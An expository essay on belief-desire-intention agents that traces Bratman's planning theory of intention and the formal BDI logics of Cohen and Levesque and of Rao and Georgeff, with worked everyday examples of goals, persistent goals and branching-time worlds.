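# Belief-desire-intention agents, and whether goals are part of their definition

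## What are beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, and what is a BDI agent?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent by three kinds of attitude: beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it wants) and intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. The model comes from the philosophy of action of the 1980s, and within a few years computer scientists had based both logics and working programs on it. The word "goal" is used throughout this work, although it isn't part of the model's name. Whether a BDI agent must have goals, or the model only offers a way of describing agents that happen to have them, depends on what "goal" and the other terms mean, and on which of several things called BDI the question is about.

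### A film and a report

Ruth wants to see a film this evening. She also wants to finish a report this evening. The only showing starts at seven and the report will take her until ten, so she knows she cannot do both. She thinks it over and decides to finish the report.

Her beliefs are the things she takes to be true, such as when the film starts and how much of the report is left. They would still be her beliefs if they were wrong, for example if the cinema had added a late showing. Her desires are the two things she wants. She knows that they conflict, but nobody would call her irrational for having both. Michael Bratman, the philosopher from whom the model descends, gives nearly the same example in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He wants to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, and knows that he cannot do both. Wanting both is harmless, but intending both, given what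 he knows, would be a mistake that others could fairly criticise.

In most BDI work, a goal is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and require the agent to believe she can achieve them. Ruth can desire both the film and the report, but she can't have both as goals. An intention adds commitment to a goal. Once Ruth commits to the report, she turns down a friend's invitation for eight o'clock, works out which part to write first, and doesn't reconsider each time she thinks of the film.

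In the example of Ruth's evening, she forms her goal and her intention at the same time, but they can form days apart. Suppose that on Monday, with four evenings still free, she ranked finishing the report above anything that would get in its way. Finishing it was then her goal. On Thursday she formed an intention by committing herself to staying in to write. The distinction is less sharp than this example suggests, since on Bratman's view she may well have intended on Monday to finish the report and merely not chosen the evening. Writers also use the terms differently. Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, expands BDI as beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans), which treats desires and goals as the same thing, whereas Rao and Georgeff distinguish them.

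### Are belief and desire enough?

An older view explains action without treating intention as a separate attitude. Its classic statement is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Davidson held that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a man's desire to signal for a cab and his belief that raising his arm will do so together cause him to raise it. Saying that he raised his arm "with the intention of signalling" only describes how the movement is related to that desire and belief. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), calls this a "glue theory", in which intention is the glue between desire, belief and action rather than a further mental state.

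The view is simple and suits decision theory, which also derives what an agent should do from her beliefs and desires. But it has trouble explaining intentions about the future. Someone may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, so there is no action yet to connect with her beliefs and desires. In 1978 Davidson came to accept that such "pure intending" exists. Other philosophers, including Robert Audi, kept the reduction by treating the intention itself as a combination of desires and beliefs.

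The fullest recent version comes from Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. On his account a person intends an outcome if three things hold:

1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that a certain situation will come about, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would start her on that behaviour with no further practical reasoning.

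Ruth wants the report finished, believes that seven o'clock will come and that writing then would help, and would simply begin writing at seven. Sinhababu measures the push behind an action by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the agent expects the action to raise the probability of satisfying it. If Ruth's push toward the film were stronger than her push toward the report, condition 3 would fail and she would not intend to write. He offers these as sufficient conditions for intention and as an account of how human minds produce intentions, not as an analysis of the concept.

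### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman had set out the rival view at length in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. He starts by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. He gives two answers in his later summary of the book. Deliberation takes time and effort, and the moment of action is often a bad time for it, so it helps to decide beforehand and let the decision stand. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, and they can do so only if some questions about the future are already settled.

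These plans are sketchy at first. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to reach the airport. He still has to work out these details, which is what he means when he says that intentions pose problems for further deliberation. If an agent does not fill in the means a plan requires by the time they are needed, the plan suffers from what Bratman calls means-end incoherence.

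The same intention also rules out some options. Bratman could take the afternoon limousine to the airport, but he has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible and he need not consider it. He chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. He still uses his desires and beliefs to weigh options, but only the options that his earlier intentions allow. This filtering reflects a requirement that Bratman calls strong consistency, which applies to intentions but not to desires. It should be possible to combine all of one's intentions into a single plan and carry out that plan in a world where one's beliefs are true.

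Authors differ over which role to list alongside these two. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) lists influence on belief, since a person who plans to attend a meeting can ordinarily reason on the assumption that she will be there. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* lists the guidance of action. The BDI logics took up a different idea, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque drew from Bratman: agents track whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again when an attempt fails, as Wooldridge and Jennings report in their survey page *Cohen and Levesque – intention* (1994). If the cab does not come, the traveller who intends to fly notices and runs for the bus. Tracking matters in these logics because a rule about when to drop an intention is useless to an agent that never finds out whether its attempts succeeded. Tracking alone is not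 enough to identify an intention, since Bratman also describes cases in which a player watches a target and aims at it without intending to hit it.

None of this would work if people constantly reconsidered their plans, so intentions also need to be stable. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on the way there learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. She might have chosen the quartet had she known earlier. Bratman distinguishes cases in which reconsidering would change her mind from cases in which the change would also be worth the trouble of reconsidering, including the trouble of undoing other arrangements. If reconsidering would change her mind but not be worth the trouble, she can reasonably go to the theatre, even though she would reasonably have gone elsewhere had she stopped to think. People rarely calculate this and instead rely on habits of reconsidering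 or not reconsidering, which Bratman judges by how well they serve the person's rational desires in the long run.

### Why he thinks intentions are not reducible

The book's direct argument uses an ordinary case, which Sinhababu quotes at length. Bratman's strongest desire for noon is to go to Tanner Library, but he might not regard the question as settled and might keep thinking about taking the afternoon off for a concert. If he intended to go to Tanner, he would be disposed to stop thinking about the concert, so a predominant desire is not yet an intention. From such cases he draws three facts about intentions that he thinks the belief-desire view fails to explain: they control conduct, they have inertia, and they serve as inputs into further reasoning. He had already noted in 1984 that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally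 attractive, and that the chosen option then organises what they do next.

A defender might try to close the gap by adding a belief, so that intending something means favouring it and believing that one will do it. The philosopher Paul Grice held a similar view, with a special act of willing in place of desire. Bratman answers with a cyclist who plans to stop at the bookstore on the way home but knows that he goes into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bike. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he still plans to. Weakening the belief to "more likely than not" creates another problem. Someone might give each of two independent errands a 60 per cent chance, which passes the test, but the chance of doing both is only 36 per cent, which fails it. Two sensible intentions would then not combine into a sensible plan, although the point of having intentions is to combine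 them.

Sinhababu argues that none of the three facts requires a separate attitude. In his view, a desire joined to a suitable belief already moves people to act, so it controls conduct. He divides inertia into two parts. The first is that people do not constantly revisit their intentions, which he thinks needs little explaining because they do not constantly revisit their beliefs either. The second is that one intention excludes another, which he attributes to beliefs about the future. He imagines Mike, who at eight in the morning has no desire to go to Tanner but believes that by noon he will have formed the intention and gone. Mike won't make other plans for noon, and since he has no present intention, his belief must be what excludes them. Sinhababu explains further reasoning by saying that a desire naturally turns attention to the means of satisfying it.

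These replies are good, and the example of Mike is hard to dismiss, but the absent-minded cyclist is the difficult case for Sinhababu. If only a belief that he will stop could keep the cyclist from making a rival plan for the same half hour, then nothing does, because he lacks that belief. Yet a rival plan would plainly conflict with what he has decided. Sinhababu could say that weakly held beliefs exclude rival plans only weakly, which is how he treats a drinker who wavers between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar. That may describe what people do, but it doesn't explain why holding both plans would be a fault. Bratman's demand for consistency is a claim about what is rational, which Sinhababu expressly leaves aside.

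The dispute over what intentions are made of matters less for the design of artificial agents than one might expect. Sinhababu's claim that intentions consist of beliefs and desires is about people, and he grants that engineers could build machines whose intentions are made of something else. The two sides also partly agree on what an intention is. On the reductive account, an intention is just a desire in the right context. Bratman denies this but still counts intention among the "pro-attitudes", the states of mind in which someone favours doing something.

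### Three things called BDI

The name BDI now covers a philosophical theory, a family of logics and a family of software designs. Bratman's theory is about people, and evidence about how people plan can count against it. A BDI logic is a formal language with symbols for the attitudes and exact rules for when a sentence containing them is true, so logicians can prove which sentences follow from others. A BDI program keeps records that its designers label as beliefs, goals or intentions, and acts on those records. Success in one does not guarantee success in the others. A proof in the logic does not show that human minds work that way, and a program may run well while violating one of the logic's axioms.

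They nevertheless developed closely together. Bratman began publishing papers on planning in 1981. In 1988 he joined David Israel and Martha Pollack, both of SRI International, a research institute in California, to specify an architecture for agents with limited resources. They objected that research on planning programs and decision theory had both ignored the time an agent takes to compute the best course of action, during which the world changes and may invalidate the assumptions behind the computation.

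Bratman and colleagues' remedy was to use an agent's existing plans to limit its deliberation. Suppose an agent has decided to read a certain book today. The means-end reasoner proposes ways of getting it, such as going to the library or the bookstore, while the opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment. A compatibility filter then discards options that conflict with plans the agent has already adopted, and the deliberation process weighs the remaining options and adopts one as a new intention. An override can bring back a discarded option for consideration if it meets conditions the designer has marked as important. The filter must take little computation compared with deliberation, or it saves nothing. Bratman and colleagues call the design a BDI architecture because it represents the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions fairly directly.

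Also at SRI, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had by then built the Procedural Reasoning System, which Pollock calls the first implemented BDI architecture. It chooses from a library of ready-made procedures instead of composing each plan from scratch, and its best-known application was diagnosing faults in the thrusters of NASA's space shuttle.

Formal logics soon followed. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) analysed intention in terms of the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. A year later, Anand Rao and Georgeff responded with a logic in which intention has equal standing with belief and desire and cannot be reduced to them. Its three operators are BEL, GOAL and INTEND, so the logic has a symbol for goals where the model's name has a D for desire. Rao and Georgeff (1995) later described the three attitudes as the informational, motivational and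 deliberative states of an agent, a description that suits software as well as minds.

### Possible worlds, and how to read GOAL(p)

These logics use possible worlds to say exactly when a sentence such as "the agent has the goal that p" is true. A possible world is a complete way things might be, with every question answered. An agent's attitude is represented by a set of these worlds, which logicians call the accessible worlds for that attitude.

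At half past six Ruth knows that her report is unfinished, but she hasn't heard whether the film has sold out. Two worlds are enough to represent her beliefs. The report is unfinished in both, but the film has sold out in world b1 and seats remain in world b2. For all Ruth believes, either could be the real world, so both are belief-accessible to her. She believes a sentence when it is true in all of her belief-accessible worlds, and has no belief either way when it is true in some and false in others. So she believes "the report is unfinished", but she doesn't believe "the film has sold out", which is false in b2, or "seats remain", which is false in b1.

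Goals work in the same way with a different set. The goal-accessible worlds are, roughly, ways for things to go that the agent has chosen to aim for. Suppose that Ruth has two of them:

| World | The report is finished by ten | It rains tonight |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | true | true |
| g2 | true | false |

Write p for "the report is finished by ten" and q for "it rains tonight". GOAL(p) is true, because p holds in both worlds. GOAL(q) is false, because q fails in g2. GOAL(not-q) is false as well, because q holds in g1. Ruth is aiming for the report and doesn't mind about the weather. It is worth keeping "she does not have the goal that q" apart from "she has the goal that not-q"; only the former is true of Ruth. The general definition in Rao and Georgeff has the same shape. If G(w, t) is the set of worlds that are goal-accessible from world w at time t, then

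GOAL(p) is true in w at t if and only if p is true at t in every world in G(w, t).

Replacing G with B or I in that line gives the definition of BEL or INTEND. The worlds also extend through time, so p can be a sentence about the future. Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single sequence of events, whereas Rao and Georgeff treat each as a tree whose branches include the choices still open to the agent.

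Whoever builds the model specifies which worlds are goal-accessible, subject to any further conditions the logic imposes. The definition does not explain what makes a world goal-accessible. A sentence that is true in every possible world is also true in every goal-accessible one, so "one plus one is two" counts as a goal of Ruth's, and of every other agent the logic can describe, although nobody pursues it. To exclude such cases, we can call a sentence a non-trivial goal if it is a goal of the agent and the agent does not already believe it to be true.

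### Three senses of "built in"

The statement that goals are part of the definition of a BDI agent could mean any of three things, which a tax return can roughly illustrate. The form may have a line for foreign income, which is a fact about the form. The tax office may reject any return that shows zero on that line, which would be a rule about what people must enter. Whether a taxpayer who fills in the line actually has the income is a fact about the taxpayer.

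The weakest claim is that the definition has a place for goals. This is true by construction in Rao and Georgeff's logic, because one of the required components of a model is the relation that picks out the goal-accessible worlds. For a program, the corresponding claim would be that the design must include some store or structure for goals.

A stronger claim is that a BDI agent must have a non-trivial goal, not just a place for goals. If GOAL is true only of things the agent already believes, the agent has the operator but is not trying to achieve anything. Whether a BDI logic permits such an agent depends on its axioms, and whether a BDI program can run without a non-trivial goal depends on how the program works.

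The logic cannot settle the strongest claim, which is that anything that fits the definition really has goals. Suppose a thermostat is set to twenty degrees and its sensor reads seventeen. We can choose a set of worlds in which the room is at twenty degrees and call them goal-accessible, which makes GOAL(the room is at twenty degrees) true of the thermostat. This goal is non-trivial by the definition above. But the logic starts from the set of worlds and has no rule for when we may ascribe that set to a device, so no theorem can establish whether the thermostat wants anything. The answer depends on whether having a goal requires only that the description predict what the system does, or requires that the system contain some part that plays the role of the goal.

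## How does Cohen and Levesque's logic build intentions out of goals?

Cohen and Levesque's logic takes belief and goal as its basic attitudes and defines an intention as a goal that meets certain further conditions, so nobody in this logic can intend anything without having a goal. They published the idea in 1987 and the full theory in 1990. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, call the reduction surprising because Cohen and Levesque set out to formalise Bratman's theory, and Bratman had argued that intentions are not reducible to beliefs and desires.

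The GOAL operator stands for something close to desire. Meyer and colleagues read it as "realistic preference", roughly a desire that the agent has already checked against her beliefs about what is possible. Later writers often rename the operator "choice", a word from Cohen and Levesque's title.

### Time lines and realism

Creel (2005) restates the original definitions in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* before trying to repair them. Each possible world in this logic is a single sequence of events, so we can call it a time line.

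Suppose it is nine o'clock on Saturday morning and Ruth has run out of milk. Four time lines matter:

| Time line | What happens | Belief-accessible | Goal-accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | She buys milk at the corner shop | yes | yes |
| h2 | She finds the corner shop shut and buys milk at the supermarket | yes | no |
| h3 | She finds the corner shop shut and goes without | yes | no |
| h4 | A milkman leaves a bottle at her door | no | no |

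Ruth would like h4 best, but she knows that the milkman retired years ago. She therefore cannot choose h4, because Cohen and Levesque impose a condition they call realism: every goal-accessible world must also be belief-accessible. In the notation of sets,

G(w, t) ⊆ B(w, t).

They also require that at least one world be goal-accessible. Together, the two conditions mean that an agent never has a goal she believes to be false. The conditions don't require her to believe that she will get what she aims for, and at nine o'clock Ruth has no view on whether she will come home with milk. Realism also has the odd consequence that everything an agent believes counts as one of her goals, because anything true in all her belief-accessible worlds is also true in her goal-accessible worlds, which are a subset of them.

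### Achievement goals and persistent goals

Most of the things people pursue are not yet the case. To express this, the logic uses LATER(p), which is true when p is false now and becomes true at some later time. An achievement goal is then

A-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER(p)) and BEL(not-p).

An agent has p as an achievement goal if p becomes true later in every world she has chosen and she believes that p is false now. Ruth has milk later on h1, and she has no milk at nine o'clock on any of the lines she considers possible, so having milk is an achievement goal of hers.

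She could lose this goal at any moment, for instance by deciding that she can't be bothered. Cohen and Levesque get commitment by restricting the circumstances in which the goal can go. Write NEVER(p) for "p is false now and always will be", and let BEFORE(q, r) mean that if r ever comes true, q comes true at or before that moment. A persistent goal is

P-GOAL(p) = A-GOAL(p) and BEFORE(BEL(p) or BEL(NEVER(p)), not GOAL(LATER(p))).

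In words, the agent has the achievement goal and will not lose it until she believes either that she has achieved it or that it is impossible. Realism already guarantees that she gives it up in those two cases. If Ruth comes to believe that she has milk, she has milk in all of her goal-accessible worlds too, so "no milk now, but milk later" is false in all of them. If she comes to believe that she will never have milk, "milk later" is false in all of them. The BEFORE condition adds that she gives up the goal only in these two cases.

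Whether an agent has a persistent goal therefore depends partly on the future. If Ruth gives up on milk at ten because she is bored, then she did not have a persistent goal at nine, whatever she thought at the time. So inspecting an agent's present state cannot establish that she is committed. Creel points out that an agent need not be aware of the BEFORE condition and so may be wrong about her own commitments.

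The condition is also too strict for many ordinary goals, because people drop means that they no longer need. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without the key to the dormitory and plans to climb the wall. Another student arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and could still do so, but he has no reason to. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a goal relative to a reason, by adding a third way out:

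P-GOAL(p, r) = A-GOAL(p) and BEFORE(BEL(p) or BEL(NEVER(p)) or r, not GOAL(LATER(p))).

Here r is any condition that makes the goal unnecessary, such as the door being open. Leaving r unspecified makes the definition flexible, but Meyer and colleagues note that it also makes it hard to prove anything beyond specific cases.

### Intending to act and intending a result

The definitions of intention use the following notation for actions. HAPPENS(a) means that action a happens next, and DONE(a) means that it has just happened. A semicolon joins steps that follow one another directly. A question mark turns a sentence into a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if the sentence is true at that point. All the actions below are the agent's own.

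An intention to do action a is

INTEND1(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a)).

Ruth intends to buy milk if she has a persistent goal of having bought it immediately after believing that she was about to do so. The belief requirement excludes accidents. Suppose she picks up a carton that she thinks is orange juice, pays, and finds at home that it contains milk. This would achieve a persistent goal of simply having bought milk, but it would not fulfil her intention, because she did not believe at the till that she was about to buy milk.

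An intention to bring about a state p is more complicated, since the agent may not yet know how she will do it:

INTEND2(p) = P-GOAL(for some e, DONE([BEL(for some e′, HAPPENS(e′; p?)) and not GOAL(not HAPPENS(e; p?))]?; e; p?)).

The agent is committed to having done some sequence of actions e that ends with p true. Just before starting, she must believe that something she is about to do will lead to p. She must also accept that e in particular may lead to p, meaning that e leads to p in at least one of her goal-accessible worlds.

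The last condition handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man believes he is about to cause his uncle's death, but he has not accepted this sequence of actions as a way of doing it. Under the definition, he has therefore not carried out his intention, which is the right result.

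Both definitions of intention begin with P-GOAL, a persistent goal, which is by definition an achievement goal. But the goal concerns the agent's own actions. Ruth's goal is to have knowingly bought milk, which is more specific than the goal that there is milk in the house.

### Ruth finds the shop shut

At half past nine Ruth reaches the corner shop and finds it shut. Line h1 is no longer belief-accessible, so by realism it can no longer be goal-accessible either. If having milk was only an achievement goal, she may now choose h2 or h3, and so may go home without milk. If it was a persistent goal, she chooses h2 and walks on to the supermarket.

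Her intention to buy milk at the corner shop depends on what the notice on the door tells her. If the shop has closed for good, she believes that she will never buy milk there, and the intention goes. If it reopens on Monday, she still believes that she can carry the intention out, so she keeps it, even after she has filled her fridge from the supermarket. The table compares the attitudes she might have had at nine o'clock:

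| Attitude at nine o'clock | The shop has closed for good | The shop reopens on Monday, and she has bought milk at the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal: having milk | may keep or drop it | achieved |
| Persistent goal: having milk | keeps it | achieved |
| Intention to bring it about that she has milk | keeps it | achieved |
| Intention to buy milk at the corner shop | drops it | keeps it |
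| The same intention, relative to a reason (r = "Ruth believes she has milk") | drops it | may drop it |

Keeping the intention until Monday is absurd, and the relative version exists to prevent it. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) present this version as a way of adopting intentions against a background of beliefs and other goals. Without such a reason, the commitment ignores the effort involved, and Ruth would have to keep looking for milk even if the nearest open shop were forty miles away. Rao and Georgeff call such an agent "fanatically committed". Bratman thinks it reasonable to reconsider an intention when reconsidering is worth the trouble. Singh, in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, likewise wants a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of agents with limited resources, and objects to the way Cohen and Levesque define commitment.

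### Recovering Bratman's three roles

Cohen and Levesque claim that the definitions account for the three roles Bratman gives intentions: they give agents problems to reason about, rule out other options, and lead agents to track their own success.

The second role follows most directly. An agent's goals must all hold in the same goal-accessible worlds, and each of those worlds must fit her beliefs. Suppose Ruth intends to buy milk with her last two pounds and believes that buying a newspaper would leave her unable to buy milk ever again. She cannot also intend to buy the newspaper before the milk. That would require goal-accessible worlds in which she does both, and none of her belief-accessible worlds are like that.

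Tracking follows from the BEFORE condition and the assumption that agents always know which of their own basic actions they have just performed. If Ruth reaches for the last carton and another customer takes it, she knows she has not bought milk. As long as she thinks she can still buy some, she keeps the goal and has reason to try again.

The first role is harder to recover. An agent who intends a result achieves her goal only if she acts in a way she has accepted as leading to that result, so she needs to find such a way. The logic contains no account of how she finds it, which Meyer and colleagues regard as the central omission. Cohen and Levesque can describe Bratman's traveller before and after he decides how to get to the airport, but they have no operation that turns his vaguer intention into the more detailed one.

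Realism also works well for the case of Bratman's absent-minded cyclist, who plans to stop at the bookstore but does not believe that he will. The logic allows him this intention because it requires only that he not believe he will never stop.

### Singh's objections

Creel reports three objections from Munindar Singh's detailed 1992 examination of the theory. The first concerns a theorem that Cohen and Levesque call "From persistence to eventualities". Under this theorem, if an agent has a persistent goal p, is never wrong when she believes p, and will not come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal, then p eventually comes true.

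Singh applies the theorem to the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If Singh has this as a persistent goal, never believes it is impossible, and is never mistaken about whether Kohl has arrived, the theorem implies that Kohl will eventually be on the summit, even if neither man does anything to bring this about. The proof depends on Cohen and Levesque's further assumption that no one pursues a goal for ever, so Singh must drop the goal at some point. He can drop a persistent goal only if he believes it is achieved or impossible. Since he never believes it is impossible, he must at some point believe that Kohl is on the summit, and he is never wrong about that.

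The reasoning is valid, so the fault must lie in Cohen and Levesque's assumptions. In real life, a person can hope idly for something until he dies. According to Singh, they meant to exclude endless procrastination as well as endless pursuit, but their formula does not exclude procrastination. He adds that they do not assume fairness, which would mean that an agent who tries something often enough eventually succeeds.

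His second objection is that the theory implies an agent cannot intend to do what she has just done. An intention to do a is a goal of having done a, and an agent can have an achievement goal only if she believes she hasn't yet achieved it. If Ruth has just knowingly rung a doorbell, she believes she has just rung it, so she can't intend to ring it again straight away. This also refutes Cohen and Levesque's claim that anyone who intends to do a and then b intends to do a.

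The third objection is that, under INTEND1, agents cannot manage several intentions at once unless they know in advance how the steps will fit together. Suppose Ruth intends to walk to the shop and buy milk, and also intends to post a letter, but has not decided which to finish first. INTEND1 requires her to believe at the outset that she is about to walk to the shop and buy milk with nothing in between. If she posts the letter on the way, she has not done what she intended under this definition, even though she comes home with the milk.

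### Commitment with expectation

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, answer the second and third objections by changing the definitions. They distinguish a weak intention, which concerns the future, from a strong one, which accompanies action. A weak intention to do a is a persistent goal of having done a with a particular outcome s. A strong intention adds a belief about the present:

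strong intention to do a = for some s, P-GOAL(DONE(a; s)) and BEL(HAPPENS(a; s)).

Cohen and Levesque include the belief in the goal, as part of what the agent is committed to. The new definition separates the belief from the goal and treats it as an expectation, which the agent can revise without giving up her commitment. Ruth can therefore have weak intentions to buy milk and to post the letter, and form a strong intention for whichever step she is about to take.

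Including the outcome deals with repeated actions. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time, and someone who rings an alarm again intends to warn the people now within earshot. Creel concedes that the problem would return if an agent needed to intend the same action with the same outcome twice in a row, but he thinks agents need not face this case in practice. That is plausible for agents who act from plans, since each step of a plan normally changes something.

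The repair has a drawback in Chisholm's case, where the accident fulfils the nephew's weak intention because that intention is only a commitment to doing something that results in his uncle's death. Creel and colleagues accept this but reply that he could not have had a strong intention to kill his uncle in that way, because he did not expect the accident.

They add an assumption against endless deferral to handle the case of Kohl on Everest. The assumption is that if an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it, then at some time she has a strong intention to bring it about. This excludes the idle dreamer, but it seems to exclude too much. Suppose Ruth has a persistent goal of getting her lost cat back, and a neighbour returns the cat before she has started to look. She drops the goal because she believes it has been achieved, but the assumption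 still requires her to intend at some time to get the cat back herself.

### Goals that an agent could never know she had achieved

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin proposed a different revision in 2004, which starts from the achievement goal. In the form that Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, give it, the agent aims to reach a point at which she believes p, and she does not believe it yet:

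revised A-GOAL(p) = GOAL(EVENTUALLY(BEL(p))) and not BEL(p).

The second half is weaker than the original. Ruth can now have the goal of having milk when she isn't sure whether there is any left in the fridge, whereas Cohen and Levesque require her to believe that there is none. The first half is stronger, and Herzig and Longin defend it by arguing that an agent should be able to give up a goal once she has achieved it, which she can do only if she comes to believe that she has.

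Their example is a general who sends a message to another general, believes that it has not arrived yet, and believes that he will never find out whether it does. Under the original definition, he can have its arrival as an achievement goal even though he expects never to know that he has achieved it, but the revised definition rules this out. Herzig and Lorini give an example of a goal that no agent could ever believe she had achieved, namely that p is true and she does not believe it.

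The argument is convincing for a machine that needs a signal to stop, but less so for people. Someone who puts a message in a bottle may badly want it to reach a reader, and parents make wills to provide for their children after their own deaths. These are not achievement goals under the revised definition, which suggests that it covers goals whose completion the agent can monitor but leaves out some other goals.

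It has a considerable advantage, though, because Herzig and Lorini can prove that such goals persist, where Cohen and Levesque had to stipulate it. They assume that everyone observes each event, and that after an event the agent's goal-accessible worlds are the earlier ones in which that event happened, moved on by one step. In each of those worlds she was going to believe p at some time. If she does not believe it yet, that time is still ahead, so she still has the goal. The proof works only if the event happened in at least one of the worlds she had chosen. A shower of rain on Ruth's walk could meet this condition. Finding the shop shut does not, since it never happens on h1, the only line she had chosen. She then has to revise her goals, and the theorem does not specify how.

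Herzig and Lorini also find the definition of intention both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it requires the agent to achieve the result by her own action. M. D. Sadek and Philippe Bretier had pointed out that a person can intend to bring about a result by getting someone else to act, and they relaxed the definition to allow this. It is too weak because it requires only that the result follow the action, not that the action cause it. Someone who expects to eat breakfast just before sunrise, and does so, could count as intending the sun to rise.

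Their own proposal replaces the condition about action with one about dependence. An agent intends p if p is her achievement goal in the revised sense and she believes that the rest of the world, including nature, will not bring p about without her. This handles the sunrise case. But it seems to wrongly exclude a person who cooks dinner while believing that her partner would otherwise have cooked it. She plainly intends that there be dinner, but she does not think it depends on her.

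## What changes when Rao and Georgeff make intention a basic attitude?

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, intention has its own set of accessible worlds, so INTEND is a basic operator alongside BEL and GOAL. This removes the link to goals that Cohen and Levesque built into their definition of intention, along with every other link between intending, wanting and believing. Without further conditions, an agent could intend to be in Paris tonight, want to be in Rome, and believe that she can reach neither. Rao and Georgeff therefore add conditions that relate the three sets of worlds. Whether an intention requires a goal depends on which of these conditions the modeller adopts.

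### Worlds that branch

Rao and Georgeff replace Cohen and Levesque's time lines with trees, each with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Differences between trees represent things she can't choose, such as the weather, so an agent who is unsure of the facts has several belief-accessible trees. According to Meyer and colleagues, the future in Cohen and Levesque's logic is open only in the sense that the agent doesn't know which line she is on, whereas in Rao and Georgeff's it really is open.

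Two new operators describe the branches. Optional(x) is true at a point in a tree if x holds on at least one branch from that point, and inevitable(x) is true if x holds on all of them. In Rao and Georgeff's example, it is optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually end.

The logic also distinguishes succeeding in an action from failing at it. An agent can choose what to attempt, but the environment determines whether she succeeds. A thief who tries to rob a bank and fails has changed the world in a way that one who stays at home has not. So succeeded(e) and failed(e) are separate formulas, and done(e) is true if either is true.

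### Pruning the tree

Suppose it is Sunday and Ruth has lost a filling. Her dentist can see her on Tuesday morning or Thursday afternoon, or she can leave the tooth alone. Her belief-accessible world, b1, has a branch for each option.

She wants the tooth filled. Cutting off the branch on which she leaves it alone gives g1, a goal-accessible tree with only the Tuesday and Thursday branches. She then settles on Tuesday, and cutting off Thursday gives i1, an intention-accessible tree with one branch. Rao and Georgeff use the term sub-world for a tree made by removing branches from the original and leaving the rest unchanged.

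The same steps work when the agent is unsure of the facts. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff describe a program that guides an arriving aircraft. The wind speed at the next point on the route is uncertain, so the program has one belief-accessible tree for each possible speed. The branches of each tree are the trajectories the aircraft could fly within its limits of speed and altitude. Removing the trajectories that would miss the desired arrival time gives the desire-accessible trees. Keeping only the best remaining trajectories, judged by criteria such as fuel consumption, then gives the intention-accessible trees.

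Two conditions turn this picture into part of the logic:

- Every belief-accessible world has a goal-accessible sub-world.
- Every goal-accessible world has an intention-accessible sub-world.

Neither condition holds in reverse. A goal-accessible world need not be a sub-world of any world the agent believes possible, and the dentist example below depends on this.

### What intending implies about wanting and believing

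The two conditions correspond to the two main axioms. Writing the arrow for "implies",

AI1: GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

AI2: INTEND(α) → GOAL(α).

In AI1, α stands only for what Rao and Georgeff call an O-formula, which is roughly a sentence with no claim that anything is inevitable. The typical case is optional(eventually p), which means that p is an option. Under AI1, if Ruth has the goal that a filling be an option, she believes that it is one. If α could be any sentence, AI1 would wrongly imply that people believe they already have whatever they want.

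The pruning shows why the restriction is needed. Suppose a filling is an option in every goal-accessible world. Every belief-accessible world has a goal-accessible sub-world, which has a branch on which Ruth gets her filling. That branch is also in the larger tree, so a filling is an option there too. The argument fails for "inevitable", because the larger tree may have other branches without a filling. In Ruth's case a filling is inevitable in g1 but not in b1, where she could still leave the tooth alone. So she has the goal that she will inevitably get the filling, but she doesn't believe that she inevitably will.

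The step from intention to goal is just as limited. Ruth intends that she will inevitably go on Tuesday, since i1 has no other branch. But it is not her goal that she will inevitably go on Tuesday, because g1 still has the Thursday branch. What follows is only that a Tuesday visit be an option:

INTEND(inevitable(eventually p)) → GOAL(optional(eventually p)) → BEL(optional(eventually p)).

The first arrow combines AI2 with the fact that whatever happens on every branch happens on at least one. Rao and Georgeff are not careful about this in one passage, where they write that an agent who intends an action to succeed must also believe, and have as a goal, that it succeeds. They define "succeeds" as success on every branch, so AI1 and AI2 imply only that the agent believes, and has as a goal, that the action succeeds on at least one branch.

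Sentences about the present that mention neither word are also O-formulas, so GOAL(the tooth is filled) implies that Ruth believes it is already filled. To represent something she is still trying to bring about, we have to use a sentence about the future, such as inevitable(eventually the tooth is filled).

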